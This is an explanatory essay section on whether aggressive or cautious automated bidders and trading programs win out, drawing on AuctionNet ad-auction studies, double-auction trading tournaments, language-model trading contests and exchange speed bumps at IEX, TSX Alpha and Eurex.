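An autobidder stops when its budget runs out, but the budget doesn't limit its goal. A program with a limited goal would stop after, say, 100 sales, even with half the budget left.

The advertiser can also raise the limit. If the shoe shop sees that its program missed cheap sales in the evening, it can double the budget the next day. Another shop might keep the same small budget for years because it can't make more shoes. The two programs would behave identically on any one day, so we can't tell from bidding records alone which advertiser has the bounded aim.

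Autobidders are therefore only a partial test of the claim that less aggressive programs lose out. Their results show how varying degrees of caution affect programs pursuing a goal within a limit, but not what happens to an advertiser who is satisfied with a certain amount and doesn't seek more.

### The AuctionNet competition

AuctionNet is a simulated ad market based on data from the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. In each simulated day, 48 bidding programs compete for more than 500,000 ad opportunities. The market uses a generalized second-price auction, which sells several ad slots at once and charges each winner the next-highest bid. To compare types of program fairly, Su and colleagues ran seven rounds and changed which advertiser each program represented, so that no type always had the largest budget.

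A four-month competition at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, used the market in 2024, and more than 1,500 teams took part. According to *Constrained Auto-Bidding via Generative Response Modeling* (2026), the official score was the value of a program's sales, multiplied by (target cost ÷ actual cost)² if the program went over its target. If a program gets 110 sales instead of 100 by letting its cost rise 10% above the target, its score falls from 100 to 91. The scoring rule was therefore designed to penalize programs for bidding so aggressively that they exceeded their target cost.

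Before the competition, Su and colleagues compared several standard methods. The best was a simple method that uses linear programming to buy the impressions with the most value per dollar. It beat programs that had learned from past bidding data, though the researchers had not adapted those programs to advertising.

Competitors later found the simple method too cautious. In *Auto-bidding in real-time auctions via Oracle Imitation Learning*, Chiappa and Wang (2024), members of one team, worked out near-optimal bids using information about the whole day, then trained a program to imitate those bids without that information. The table shows some of their results. A ratio above 1 in the third column means the program stayed below its target cost on average.

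| Program | Budget spent | Target ÷ actual cost | Sales | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | 55% | 1.10 | 338 | 332 |
| Reinforcement learning, weaker version | 78% | 0.81 | 413 | 292 |
| Reinforcement learning, stronger version | 87% | 0.91 | 518 | 385 |
| Imitation of near-optimal bids | 99% | 0.98 | 611 | 466 |

The linear-programming bidder left almost half its budget unspent and made far fewer sales than the best program. The weaker reinforcement-learning program sold more than the linear-programming bidder but scored less, because it went well over its target. The best program spent nearly everything while staying close to the target. The test used recorded bids from rivals, which could not change in response, so the results don't show what would happen if every advertiser spent its budget this efficiently.

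Bidding high can also waste money when a page has several slots. In an example from the same paper, the top slot on one page costs 1 and brings 0.100 expected sales. Buying the second slot on both that page and another page also costs 1 in total but brings 0.112. The researchers' best solutions therefore often bid less than proportionally on the most promising impressions.

Chiappa and Gangopadhyay report in *General Track Winner (Dsat2) Presentation* that Chiappa's team came first in the competition's official phase but sixth in the final. Another prize-winning team described its program as "risk-avoiding" (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2024, *General Track Winner (MingGeZheJiu) Presentation*). The Chinese video company Kuaishou reports that its team won both competition tracks (Kuaishou Tech, *NeurIPS 2024 Auto‑Bidding in Large‑Scale Auctions*).

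A program could spend more of its budget and still exceed its target less often. The team that came third in the track for generative models reported that its program spent 95.4% of the budget, compared with 70.9% for linear programming (*NeurIPS Auto Bidding in Large Scale Auctions Rank3 Solution*). The share of advertisers that went more than 20% over their target fell from 39.6% to 31.3%. The winning programs were better at choosing impressions, which is different from being willing to pay more for them.

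### Cautious and aggressive programs in the same market

In *PlatformBid*, Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct contest. They gave 24 of the 48 AuctionNet advertisers the program under test and the other 24 a standard program called a Decision Transformer, which predicts the next bidding adjustment from a record of earlier ones. All 48 could respond to each other during the day.

One tested program, a version of the Decision Transformer, learned from the competition score, so it takes the target cost into account. When all 48 advertisers used it, they spent only 83% of their budgets, or 58% in a second dataset where sales are about ten times rarer. Another program, GAVE, spent the full budgets in both datasets. *Generative auto bidding with value guided explorations*, by GAVE's developers, reports that the program's core methods won the competition's generative track.

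The figures in the table are averages per advertiser. Yang and colleagues give averages for the tested group and for all 48 advertisers, and the rivals' figures are calculated from those.

| | Cautious program, sales common | GAVE, sales common | Cautious program, sales rare | GAVE, sales rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales of tested group | 333 | 356 | 44 | 29 |
| Sales of rivals | 358 | 304 | 31 | 35 |
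| Score of tested group | 322 | 288 | 44 | 21 |
| Score of rivals | 322 | 238 | 29 | 35 |
| Score when all 48 use it | 312 | 242 | 27 | 16 |

When sales were common, GAVE sold more than the cautious program and its rivals sold 15% less. Its own score was lower than the cautious program's, but its rivals' scores fell even further. This resembles Schaffer's case of a firm that gets ahead of its rivals by hurting them more than itself. Someone who judged programs by their share of sales would choose GAVE, even though the cautious program is better for an advertiser who cares about its own score.

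When sales were rare, GAVE did worse than both the cautious program and its rivals on both measures. The cautious program outsold its rivals by more than 40%. The ranking of the two programs was therefore the reverse of their ranking when sales were frequent. However, the two halves of the market consisted of different advertisers, possibly with different budgets, so comparisons across a row are safer than comparisons down a column.

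Yang and colleagues also argue that programs do well when they cooperate. Of the nine programs they tested, those that kept all advertisers at a similar distance from their targets tended to score higher. They interpret small differences in this distance as a sign of cooperation and large ones as destructive competition. This is weak evidence for their argument. When sales were rare, GAVE tied for the smallest differences but had the third-lowest score. A poorly designed program could also produce large differences and low scores without competing especially hard.

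### Learning programs that lower prices together

Yang and colleagues had to add a minimum price to their market because programs sometimes lowered their bids together, especially when sales were rare. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, show how programs can do this without any agreement. They studied programs that learn from repeated auctions until they do almost as well as the best single bid would have done.

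In simulations, two such programs compete in a second-price auction, one for an advertiser with a value of 1 and the other for an advertiser with a value of 0.5. The first program wins almost every time and pays about 0.27 on average, less than the 0.5 one would expect. The second program loses whether it bids 0.1 or 0.5, so it never learns to prefer the higher bid. Its bids spread out between 0 and 0.5, which lowers the price the first program pays.

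This gives advertisers a reason to exaggerate. An advertiser with a value of 0.4 would normally lose to one with a value of 0.5. But if it tells its own program that its value is 1, the program wins almost every auction at an average price of about 0.27, and the advertiser gains about 0.13 each time. Exaggerating fails in a first-price auction because the price settles near the lower of the two reported values, so the advertiser would pay about 0.5 for something worth 0.4. Kolumbus and Nisan prove the first-price result for a broad class of learning programs, provided their bids settle into a stable pattern. *Optimal Type-Dependent Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Autobidding Agents with Budgets* (2025) extends it to programs with goals other than profit.

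A mixture of aggressive and mild bidders can also be stable. In a first-price auction for two ad slots, Kolumbus and Nisan looked for reported values that neither of two equal advertisers would want to change. One advertiser exaggerated its value as much as possible, and the other understated its value somewhat. As in the Hawk–Dove game, being mild was the best response to an aggressive rival. Together the advertisers kept 89% of the slots' value, leaving the auctioneer 11%, compared with 31% when both reported truthfully.

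These models have only two bidders. Kolumbus and Nisan expect the loss to the auctioneer to be smaller in real auctions, where many advertisers compete and their values vary.

### Language models as bidders

Since 2025, researchers have tried to improve bidding programs with large language models, so far with modest gains. *LBM* (Li, 2026) explains that language models bid poorly when used directly because bidding requires precise numbers and specialized knowledge. *On the Role of Language Representations in Auto-Bidding* (2026) found that text produced useful signals but could not replace numerical data. Language models are also too slow to answer every bid request.

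The usual solution is to let the language model plan and a smaller program bid. *AIGB-R1* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model reads an advertiser's past results before the day begins and chooses a strategy, including how much risk to take. A small model then sets the multiplier throughout the day. The system scored 385 on AuctionNet, and 367 without the language model. GAVE scored 376, Li's system 348 and the standard Decision Transformer 329. *TUGB* (November 2026) reports a score of 380 for a program already in use on a live ad platform.

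Budget affected scores more than the choice among the best programs did. With a 25% larger budget, GAVE scored 421 instead of 376, well above the newest program's score with the normal budget. A researcher who saw only the results might mistake a larger budget for a better program.

The rankings may also depend on rivals staying the same. Yang and colleagues note that the standard AuctionNet test replaces one advertiser at a time and keeps the others' recorded bids unchanged. In Dou and colleagues' comparison, GAVE scored 376 and the more cautious Decision Transformer scored 334. When Yang and colleagues had all 48 advertisers use the same program, the order reversed: GAVE scored 242 and the Decision Transformer 312. The two studies may have set the programs up differently, but a high score against fixed rivals doesn't guarantee a high score when every advertiser uses the program.

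### Who gains and loses share

One bidding program can replace another across a platform without any advertiser losing business. Kuaishou tested a new program against its existing one for 13 days, giving each a third of the traffic on its live-streaming ad platform. The new program increased advertisers' spending by 0.30% and the platform's measure of their sales by 0.68%. Kuaishou then adopted it for the whole platform. Selection among programs was very fast here, but the platform made the choice for advertisers.

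The platform's criteria may even work against aggressive programs. Yang and colleagues write that a new program should be adopted only if it helps the advertisers who use it without harming those who don't. GAVE would probably have failed that test when sales were common, because its rivals made 304 sales each, compared with an average of 348 when all 48 advertisers used the standard program.

Large buyers can profit from bidding less. In *From Mad Men to Maths Men*, Decarolis and Rovigatti (2021) studied nearly 40 million Google keyword auctions. They found that advertisers increasingly bid through a few intermediaries, and estimated that the average rise in concentration caused by mergers among these intermediaries reduced Google's revenue by about 11%.

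To see why, suppose an agency represents two advertisers with values of $4 and $3 in a second-price auction, and the best outside bid is $1. If the two bid separately, the winner pays $3. If the agency keeps the second client's bid below $1, the first client pays $1. The agency can compensate the second client by letting it win other auctions. Pan and colleagues cite a similar pattern in auctions of US government debt, where large institutional buyers bid further below their values than small ones did. In both markets, buyers with a large share had more reason to bid cautiously.

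The studies discussed here don't establish whether advertisers lose market share by bidding cautiously. None records an advertiser or buying platform losing share because it bid too cautiously, and none follows shares over several years, so there is no equivalent of the yearly selection rate for the E-mini. Aggarwal and colleagues describe the adoption of automated bidding as strong but give no percentage. The closest evidence of exit is a 2019 report, cited by Pan and colleagues, that 10% of advertisers stopped bidding on one exchange after it switched to first-price auctions, a change that made unshaded bids more expensive.

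## Trading tournaments that give every program the same speed and capital

On AuctionNet, a larger budget raised scores more than a better program did, and in Stockholm the fastest firm earned nearly five times as much as a slower one. Tournaments can remove both advantages by giving every program the same opportunities to trade and the same time to respond, so that lasting differences in profit come from strategy. In the tournaments described here, the best strategy usually depended on which other strategies were in the market, and some winning strategies did worse as they became more common.

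### The Santa Fe tournament

In March 1990, the Santa Fe Institute, a research center in New Mexico, held a tournament for programs that trade in a double auction, a market where both buyers and sellers name prices. An order book is one kind of double auction. The rules are in the institute's documentation for entrants, *Double Auction Tournament* (1989).

Each program bought or sold imaginary tokens. Buyers had a private value for each token and sellers had a private cost. If a buyer who valued a token at 300 paid 200 to a seller whose cost was 100, each made a profit of 100.

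Trading alternated between two steps. In the first, every buyer could name a bid and every seller could name an offer. In the second, the buyer with the highest bid could accept the lowest offer, or the seller with the lowest offer could accept the highest bid. The software broke ties at random. The organizers divided time into steps because network delays varied, and this also meant that a program gained nothing by answering early.

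The organizers shared $10,000 among the entrants in proportion to their programs' profits. Opportunities weren't perfectly equal, since a program that could both buy and sell played more games than one that could only buy or only sell.

In *Characterizing Effective Trading Strategies*, Rust, Miller and Palmer (1994) compared 30 programs from the tournaments of 1990 and 1991. A simple rule of thumb earned significantly more than programs that forecast prices, calculated optimal bids or learned from experience. It also did well in many market conditions.

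The economist Todd Kaplan wrote the winning program, which lets other traders do the bargaining. When buying, it acts only if the best offer is below every price paid in the previous period, the gap between the best bid and offer has become small, or time is running out. Suppose the best bid is 180, the best offer is 200 and a token is worth 300 to the buyer. The program bids 200 to become the highest bidder, then accepts the offer. It makes 100 without having helped to bring the price down.

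Later writers call this program the Kaplan Sniper, but it doesn't need speed or stale quotes. It is aggressive in the sense exchanges use, because it trades against waiting offers. However, it is inactive most of the time, so its success isn't evidence that frequent trading or high bidding is profitable.

### When the winner became common

The organizers also ran an evolutionary version, in which more profitable programs made up a larger share of the traders in later games. Kaplan's program spread at first, but it depends on other traders to name prices. As it spread, more traders were waiting for someone else to move, the market worked less well, and the program lost its advantage.

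A simple example shows why. Suppose some traders post prices and others wait, and traders meet in random pairs. Each trade creates a profit of 4. Two posters split it equally. A waiter who meets a poster gets 3 and leaves 1, and two waiters run out of time without trading. The average profits are:

| Waiters' share of traders | Profit of a waiter | Profit of a poster |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7 | 1.9 |
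| 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 1.1 |

Waiters gain share when they make up less than half the market and lose share when they make up more, which is the frequency dependence of the Hawk–Dove game. At an even split, where shares stop changing, every trader earns 1.5, less than the 2 each would earn if all of them posted prices.

The original mixture of programs didn't have this problem. Miller, Palmer and Rust reported in a working paper on the same tournaments that these programs together achieved nearly 100% of the possible gains from trade.

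### Tables of profits for every mixture

Later researchers compared a few standard strategies. Snashall and Cliff (2019) describe the history of these strategies in *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate*. Dave Cliff's ZIP, from 1997, sets a profit margin and keeps adjusting it in response to other traders' prices. GD, which Steven Gjerstad and John Dickhaut published in the same year, uses recent bids and offers to estimate the chance that the market will accept each price. It then chooses the price that maximizes this chance multiplied by the profit. Bid-shading programs make the same calculation in first-price ad auctions.

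In 2001, IBM researchers let ZIP and GD trade alongside people in six laboratory sessions, and both programs earned more than the people. Gerald Tesauro and Rajarshi Das then introduced a modified GD and described it as the strongest published strategy. They tested strategies in evenly divided markets and also placed a single trader of one type among many of another. The second test is useful for studying selection because a new strategy usually starts out rare. An extended version, GDX, followed in 2002 and also accounts for trades that a program might still make later.

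William Walsh and colleagues (2002) worked out how shares would change if profitable strategies spread. Their method has three steps:

1. Simulate the market with every possible mixture of the strategies and record what each strategy earns. For 20 traders and three strategies, there are 231 mixtures.
2. For any given set of shares in a large population, use this table to calculate each strategy's expected profit.
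3. Apply the replicator equation and see where the shares stop changing.

They applied this to double-auction strategies, including Kaplan's. There can be more than one resting point, and the winning strategy then depends on the starting mixture. The method also assumes that profits turn into share, which is premise 3 of the selection argument, so it can't support that premise.

### What "aggressive" means in the Adaptive-Aggressive trader

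The best-known later strategy, Adaptive-Aggressive, comes from *Strategic Bidding in Continuous Double Auctions* (Vytelingum, Cliff and Jennings, 2008). The paper defines an aggressive trader as one that gives up some profit for a better chance of trading, and a passive trader as one that holds out for a more profitable price at a higher risk of not trading.

Suppose the Adaptive-Aggressive program, AA, is buying something worth $4 and estimates from recent trades that the market price is about $3. A passive bid of $2.60 would earn $1.40, but few sellers would accept it. Raising the bid to an aggressive $3.20 would cut the profit to 80 cents but make a seller much more likely to accept.

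AA adjusts its aggressiveness after every bid, offer and trade. It can become more aggressive when it fails to trade and more passive when it succeeds. After each trade, it also adjusts how much a given level of aggressiveness changes its price, depending on how volatile prices have been.

Aggressiveness in this sense is similar to bidding high in an ad auction. It is a tactic rather than an aim, since AA is designed to maximize its own profit whether it bids aggressively or passively. Even if AA beat every other strategy, that would show the value of adjusting bids well, not of always bidding aggressively.

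In tests by Vytelingum and colleagues, markets where every trader used AA captured up to 5.2% more of the possible gains than markets using ZIP or GDX. In an evolutionary analysis that let buyers and sellers adopt different strategies, they estimated a probability of 0.85 that traders would adopt AA. De Luca and Cliff (2011) put people and programs in the same real-time market. AA did better against people than ZIP, GD or GDX did, and De Luca and Cliff suggested that it might be the best published strategy.

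### Why the Adaptive-Aggressive trader lost its lead

The first serious challenge to AA was Daniel Vach's 2015 master's thesis, which Snashall and Cliff summarize. Vach filled small markets with AA and one other strategy, varying AA's share from one-sixth to five-sixths of the traders. GDX beat AA only when AA made up at least half the market. ZIP beat AA only when one trader in six used ZIP.

These results suggest that neither AA nor its rival would disappear if the more profitable program gained market share. Against GDX, AA would gain share when it had less than a third of the market and lose share when it had more than half, so it would settle in between. ZIP would survive against AA with between a sixth and a third of the market. These estimates are rough because Vach tested only a few proportions, but they are similar to the stable mixture in the example with waiters and posters.

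Vach also tried all the three-way mixtures. GDX did best in 14 markets, AA in 10 and ZIP in one, not counting the three markets where everyone used the same strategy.

Cliff, who had helped write both the original AA paper and the later claim of dominance, then tested AA much more thoroughly in *Exhaustive Testing of Trader-agents in Realistically Dynamic Continuous Double Auction Markets* (Cliff, 2019), which analyzed over 3.4 million simulated sessions. AA was competitive in traditional laboratory conditions, where all traders receive new orders at the same time and the underlying price rarely changes. But when orders arrived continuously and the price kept moving, simpler strategies routinely beat it. One of these, SHVR, just improves on the best price by a cent whenever it can do so without a loss.

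Snashall and Cliff returned to the simpler conditions and added GDX, which Cliff had not tested. They used 16 buyers and 16 sellers, and ran 100 trials for each of the 969 possible mixtures of four strategies. Three of the strategies were AA, GDX and ASAD, a version of ZIP that tries to detect sudden price changes. The fourth was either ZIP or ZIC, which quotes random prices but never trades at a loss.

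The table shows average profits as a percentage of what each strategy's traders would have made under an ideal matching of buyers and sellers. Traders can exceed 100% by taking some of the profit that others would have made.

| Market conditions | Fourth strategy | AA | GDX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, new orders arrive together | ZIP | 99.7 | 98.9 |
| Stable, new orders arrive together | ZIC | 95.1 | 95.8 |
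| Stable, new orders arrive continuously | ZIP | 99.0 | 99.9 |
| Stable, new orders arrive continuously | ZIC | 95.3 | 98.2 |
| Sudden or continuous changes | ZIP | 90.0 | 93.8 |
| Sudden or continuous changes | ZIC | 85.1 | 89.8 |

GDX had a higher average than AA in five of the six comparisons. In the changing markets, it beat AA in all 18 tests, and all but two of the differences were statistically significant. In the first pair of rows, replacing ZIP with ZIC reversed the order of AA and GDX.

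Snashall and Cliff's results clearly contradict the claim that AA is best whoever else is trading. Their conclusion that GDX "routinely and reliably dominates AA" is too strong for the stable markets, because AA won in one of the four in every version of the test. The averages also give equal weight to every mixture, whereas selection would make some mixtures more common than others.

### What equal speed hides

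The equal speed that makes these tournaments useful may also explain GDX's success. The simulator lets every program finish calculating before anything else happens. Snashall and Cliff found that GDX needed about 78 microseconds to choose a price, compared with about 6 for AA and 5 for ZIP.

That difference would matter on a real exchange, because GDX was about 72 microseconds slower than AA and the median winning margin in the London races was 46 microseconds. Snashall and Cliff point out that a faster program could trade at least ten times while GDX calculated one price. They had not tried to make their code fast, so an optimized version of GDX might close some of the gap.

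*Which Trading Agent is Best?* (2020) found that the ranking of strategies changed when programs ran in parallel, as they do in real markets. Hanifan and Cartlidge also added reaction times to simulated trading in *Fools Rush In* (2020), and found that speed matters but being faster isn't always better. So a strategy that wins at equal speed may lose once computing time counts, and a firm that buys faster machines may need a different strategy.

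### Contests between language models

Since 2025, several groups have given language models equal sums of money and let them trade. The best-known contest is Alpha Arena, run by the research company Nof1. In its first season, from October 18 to November 3, 2025, six models each received $10,000 in real money and the same instructions and market data. They traded cryptocurrencies without human help and, Asianet Newsable reported, without access to news.

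ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances. The returns in the table are calculated from them.

| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Together the models lost about 30% of their money. Other reports put GPT-5's loss at nearly 63%, which doesn't affect the ranking.

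The ranking would have been different a week earlier. ForkLog's *DeepSeek Surpasses GPT-5 in Cryptocurrency Trading Competition* reported that after nine days, DeepSeek had $22,031 and Qwen had $18,014. DeepSeek then lost more than $11,500, which exceeds the final gap of about $8,100 between first and last place. When one model's balance can move that much in about a week, a single 17-day run is very weak evidence of which model trades best. Nof1 warned that the results might be due to luck.

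The profits also came from few trades. ShiZhen AI (2025), in *Why GPT‑5 Lost 72% While Chinese AI Models Gained 32%*, gave interim figures for October 23, when Qwen was up 32% after 22 trades and DeepSeek was up 22% after nine. Only seven of Qwen's 22 trades (31.8%) had made money, so a few large gains accounted for its lead.

Fees can make frequent trading expensive in this kind of contest. The models traded perpetual contracts, which are futures with no expiry date. These let a trader take a position several times larger than its deposit, but the exchange charges its fee on the whole position. At a fee of 0.045%, a model with $10,000 would pay $90 to open and close a $100,000 position, or 0.9% of its account. Doing this 22 times would cost about a fifth of the starting money, even if prices didn't move.

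A longer contest in 2026 produced a different order. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* describes six weeks of live trading by eight models under equal conditions. Qwen came first again, gaining nearly 10%, but DeepSeek finished last, losing about 15%. GPT roughly broke even. Models that traded more didn't necessarily earn more. Qwen's two wins suggest skill, but if all eight models had been equally good, the winner of the first contest would still have had a one-in-eight chance of winning the second. The two contests may also have used different versions of each model.

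The software around a model can also matter. *When Agents Trade* (2025) tested several trading systems with interchangeable language models and found that the model alone was a poor guide to results. One system lost 38.72% on Tesla shares with GPT-4.1 but gained 21.91% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Another system, which combines the views of sixteen specialized agents, depended less on the choice of model.

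Alpha Arena is a poor test of the selection claim, mainly because the models barely competed with each other. A $10,000 account is tiny compared with the market for Bitcoin, so one model's trades had almost no effect on what the others could earn. The contest was closer to six separate tests of forecasting and risk control than to a double auction. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) has a more suitable design, in which language models trade with each other in a double auction. It studies whether they reach the same prices as human traders would.

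### From tournaments to real markets

Simulated traders never have to leave the market, since a ZIP trader that loses profitable trades to GDX in one session starts the next with new orders and no debts. A real firm has to pay staff and may run out of money before its strategy recovers. In the evolutionary versions, the researchers decide how quickly a strategy's profits increase its share of the traders, so the number of rounds it takes to spread can't be converted into years.

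The demand is also artificial, because the experimenter tells each trader what a token or share is worth to it, while a trading firm has to work this out for itself. Most of the standard strategies also trade one unit at a time and consider only price. As Snashall and Cliff note, real traders have to weigh price against an order's size and how urgently they need to complete it.

Researchers can test only strategies they know about, and trading firms keep theirs secret. The long dispute about AA involved about half a dozen published strategies, several of them variations on ZIP or GD. Replacing one weak strategy with another could reverse the order of the top two, so a secret strategy that is common in real markets could easily do the same.

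The tournaments also varied the programs' methods much more than their aims. Kaplan's program, AA and GDX all try to make as much profit as possible, and the Santa Fe prize gave entrants no reason to submit a program that stopped after earning a fixed amount. Researchers could easily test such a program in a simulator by giving half the GDX traders a profit limit, keeping everything else the same, and letting each group's share follow its profits. The capped traders would earn less whenever they reached the limit, so they would lose share. If traders instead stayed in the market whenever they covered their costs, as in Alchian's account, capped traders could survive indefinitely as long as their limit was above those costs.

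## Speed bumps and limits on how orders are sent

Trading tournaments remove the advantage of speed, and some exchanges have tried to reduce it in live markets with speed bumps, which delay orders by a few thousandths of a second or less. The results help test premise 5 of the selection argument, that market rules cannot remove the advantage of aggressive programs. When the German derivatives exchange Eurex delayed aggressive orders in options, fast traders became less active there, and the exchange reports that some smaller firms began quoting again. But some of the fast trading probably moved to a rival exchange. In Eurex's stock-index futures, which have no such delay, one firm has gone to court over a head start of about three billionths of a second.

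### How a delay helps a quote's owner

Suppose program A is offering to sell at 101 when news raises the value of the share to 104. The fastest sniper's order reaches the exchange 50 microseconds after the news, and A's cancellation arrives 10 microseconds later. The table shows when each would take effect under four rules, in microseconds after the news.

| Rule | Sniper's order | Change to A's quote | Result |
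|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 50 | 60 | A loses 3 per share |
| Delay of 350 for all messages | 400 | 410 | A loses 3 per share |
| Delay of 350 for all messages, but the exchange reprices A's quote itself | 400 | 200 | A loses nothing |
| Delay of 1,000 for aggressive orders only | 1,050 | 60 | A loses nothing |

A symmetric delay slows the cancellation as much as the snipe, so the same firm wins as without the delay. It protects A only if the exchange's own computer tracks prices elsewhere and moves A's quote without going through the delay. In the third row, the exchange takes 200 microseconds to react, which is slower than either firm, but the delay gives it enough time to move the quote before the snipe arrives.

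An asymmetric delay gives A a head start, so A can be almost a full millisecond slower than the sniper and still cancel its quote in time. The slowest quote owners may need a longer delay. In the London races, participants outside the top six rarely tried to cancel within the race window, which lasted at most half a millisecond.

If a delay stops most snipes, market makers can break even with a much narrower spread. Suppose 25 of A's 100 trades are snipes that follow price jumps of 4, so A needs a half-spread of 25/100 × 4 = 1 to break even. If the delay stops 20 of those snipes, 5 of the remaining 80 trades are snipes. A then breaks even with a half-spread of 5/80 × 4 = 0.25, and the full spread can fall from 2 to 0.5.

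A can also use this head start against ordinary investors. Suppose a pension fund's program buys 300 shares by sending orders for 100 to each of three exchanges, the third of which delays aggressive orders. A market maker sees the purchases on the first two exchanges and cancels its offer on the third before the fund's order gets through. The fund then has to pay more for the last 100 shares.

Firms still have a reason to be fast, because the first order through the delay gets the trade. Mariana Khapko and Marius Zoican tested how much firms would spend on speed under different rules. According to Le Moign's *Securing Passive Liquidity* (2024), they found that an asymmetric delay reduced spending by 20%, while a symmetric one made no difference.

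### IEX and its automatic repricing

IEX, a US stock exchange, sends incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled optical fiber, which delays them by 350 microseconds. It receives other exchanges' prices without this delay and uses them to reprice certain orders, as in the third row of the table. At first, this protected only pegged orders, whose prices follow the best bid or offer in the market.

IEX began as a dark pool in 2013 and kept the same speed bump when it became an exchange in 2016. Edwin Hu found that spreads fell by 1.8 to 2.9 basis points, or about 3%, after the switch. Le Moign reads this as evidence that the speed bump reduced adverse selection. But the improvement may have had little to do with the speed bump, because the main change in 2016 was that IEX could display quotes that the rest of the market had to respect.

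In October 2020, IEX extended its protection to displayed quotes with a new order type, the D-Limit order. When IEX's formula detects signs that the best price is about to change, such as bids disappearing from other exchanges, IEX moves a D-Limit order to a slightly less attractive price. A bid at $10.05 might move to $10.04, so a sniper who expects the price to fall can no longer sell at $10.05.

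Citadel Securities asked a federal appeals court to overturn the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC's) approval of this order type. It argued that investors would try to trade at displayed prices and find that the prices had moved. The court rejected the challenge in July 2022, accepting the SEC's finding that the order type did not discriminate unfairly. According to IEX, the signal is on for only a second or two per stock on an average day. If so, repricing mostly hurts firms that try to trade just as prices are changing, and other investors seldom encounter it.

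Passive traders have not moved to IEX in large numbers, although any firm that posts orders could have had this protection for years. IEX's share of US stock trading has grown but is still only around 3%. Some firms may care more about fees, or about how many aggressive orders they can expect to trade against.

In September 2025, the SEC also approved an options exchange run by IEX, again over the objections of Citadel Securities. The exchange combines the 350-microsecond delay with a tool that can cancel or reprice market makers' quotes. The tool could matter more for options than for shares, because a jump in one share's price can make hundreds of option quotes stale at once.

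US regulators have been less willing to accept a delay for aggressive orders alone. In 2019, Cboe, a large exchange operator, proposed delaying aggressive orders on its EDGA stock exchange by up to 4 milliseconds. It wanted to give slower firms time to update their quotes before firms with microwave links between Chicago and New Jersey could trade on price changes in the Chicago futures market. The SEC rejected the plan in February 2020 because Cboe had not shown that the delay was narrow enough for its purpose. The delay would have slowed every aggressive order, including those from investors without such links. EDGA never used it, so there is no trading data from which to judge who would have gained.

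### The random delay on TSX Alpha

Alpha is the Canadian exchange where Brogaard and Garriott studied the arrival of HFT firms. Its owner relaunched it in September 2015 with a random delay of 1 to 3 milliseconds on aggressive orders and on passive orders below a minimum size. Passive orders that met the minimum avoided the delay but carried an extra fee.

Haoming Chen and colleagues (2017) found that high-frequency market makers stayed active but that quoted spreads and effective spreads (what traders actually pay) rose by 0.6 basis points. The exempt market makers could see a large order trading on other exchanges and withdraw their quotes on Alpha before the rest of it arrived, as in the pension fund example. On this evidence, they gained at the expense of investors who needed to trade on several exchanges at once.

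*Speed Segmentation on Exchanges*, a 2018 study by Lisa Anderson and colleagues, found no evidence that the relaunch had changed trading costs across the Canadian market. The two studies' findings may differ partly because Alpha changed its fees when it introduced the delay, so the effect of the delay alone is hard to isolate. Neither result shows whether passive firms as a group gained share. A firm could also have avoided the delay and still sniped on other exchanges.

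### Eurex's delay for aggressive orders in options

Eurex provides better evidence because it delayed only aggressive orders, and many of the same options also traded on a rival exchange that had no delay. Eurex introduced the delay, called Passive Liquidity Protection, in June 2019 for options on German and French shares. In August 2020, it extended the delay to options on other shares and on the DAX, the German stock index.

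Eurex holds aggressive orders for between 1 and 3 milliseconds, depending on the product, and lets passive orders through without this delay, according to its July 2021 paper *Passive Liquidity Protection*. The delay applies to every firm's aggressive orders, so a market maker that wants to snipe has to wait too. Quote owners cannot see which orders are waiting, so they can react only to public information, such as a price change in the underlying share.

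The Dutch trading firm Optiver argues in *The verdict is in for Eurex's passive liquidity protection* that options market makers need this kind of help because they may be quoting thousands of contracts when news arrives and can often cancel only one quote at a time. A sniper can target a few of those quotes through several connections and lose little if it fails.

Eurex measured "protected volume", the amount that aggressive orders would have traded if the quote's owner had not changed or withdrawn it during the delay. It came to between 2% and 4% of order-book volume. Snipers, the professional traders looking for short-lived opportunities, accounted for more than 95% of it, and clients' orders for only 0.1%. The figure probably understates how much sniping the delay prevented, since a sniper that expects to fail may stop sending orders.

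Six months after the delay began in DAX options, the average spread was 18% narrower and the amount on offer at the best prices was more than 30% larger. Eurex also reports that smaller firms began competing at the best price, and that some that had stopped quoting in the order book entirely came back. That would be strong evidence against premise 5, because a rule change would have brought back passive firms that competition had driven out. But Eurex doesn't give the number of firms or their share of trading, and it has a commercial interest in the result. The comparison also has no control group, and spreads may have narrowed because markets had calmed down after the turmoil of March 2020.

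### The comparison with Euronext

Le Moign studied the original launch in French share options, using Euronext, the rival exchange in Paris, as a control group. The method, difference-in-differences, compares the change on Eurex with the change on Euronext over the same months. If spreads fell by 10% on Eurex and 4% on Euronext, for example, the estimated effect of the delay would be the extra 6-point fall. This assumes that the two exchanges would otherwise have moved together and that the delay did not affect Euronext.

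The data covered trades in 2019, from five months before the launch to seven months after it. Eurex had 51% of the volume and Euronext 49%. Both exchanges offered options on 63 French companies, Eurex alone covered another 17, and Euronext alone another 25. Options traded less often than shares, with about 1,600 transactions a day on Eurex across thousands of contracts.

In the main comparison, the quoted spread on Eurex fell by 15.9% but the effective spread fell by only 0.6%, so quotes improved much more than the prices people traded at. The realized spread, which is what firms posting quotes keep after prices have moved, fell by 1.2%. The protected firms therefore don't seem to have earned more per trade. Trading volume on Eurex fell by 5.1%, but the split between the exchanges stayed roughly stable over the year, so passive firms on Eurex had better protection without winning a noticeably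 larger share of the market.

Le Moign then separated options by where they traded. Depth is the amount on offer at the best prices, and HFT presence is a rough estimate based on trading patterns.

| Group of options | Spread | Depth | HFT presence |
|---|---|---|---|
| On Eurex, also available on Euronext | −8.5% | +17.3% | Fell |
| On Eurex only | No significant change | No significant change | Fell |
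| On Euronext | −7.2% | +23.7% | Rose |

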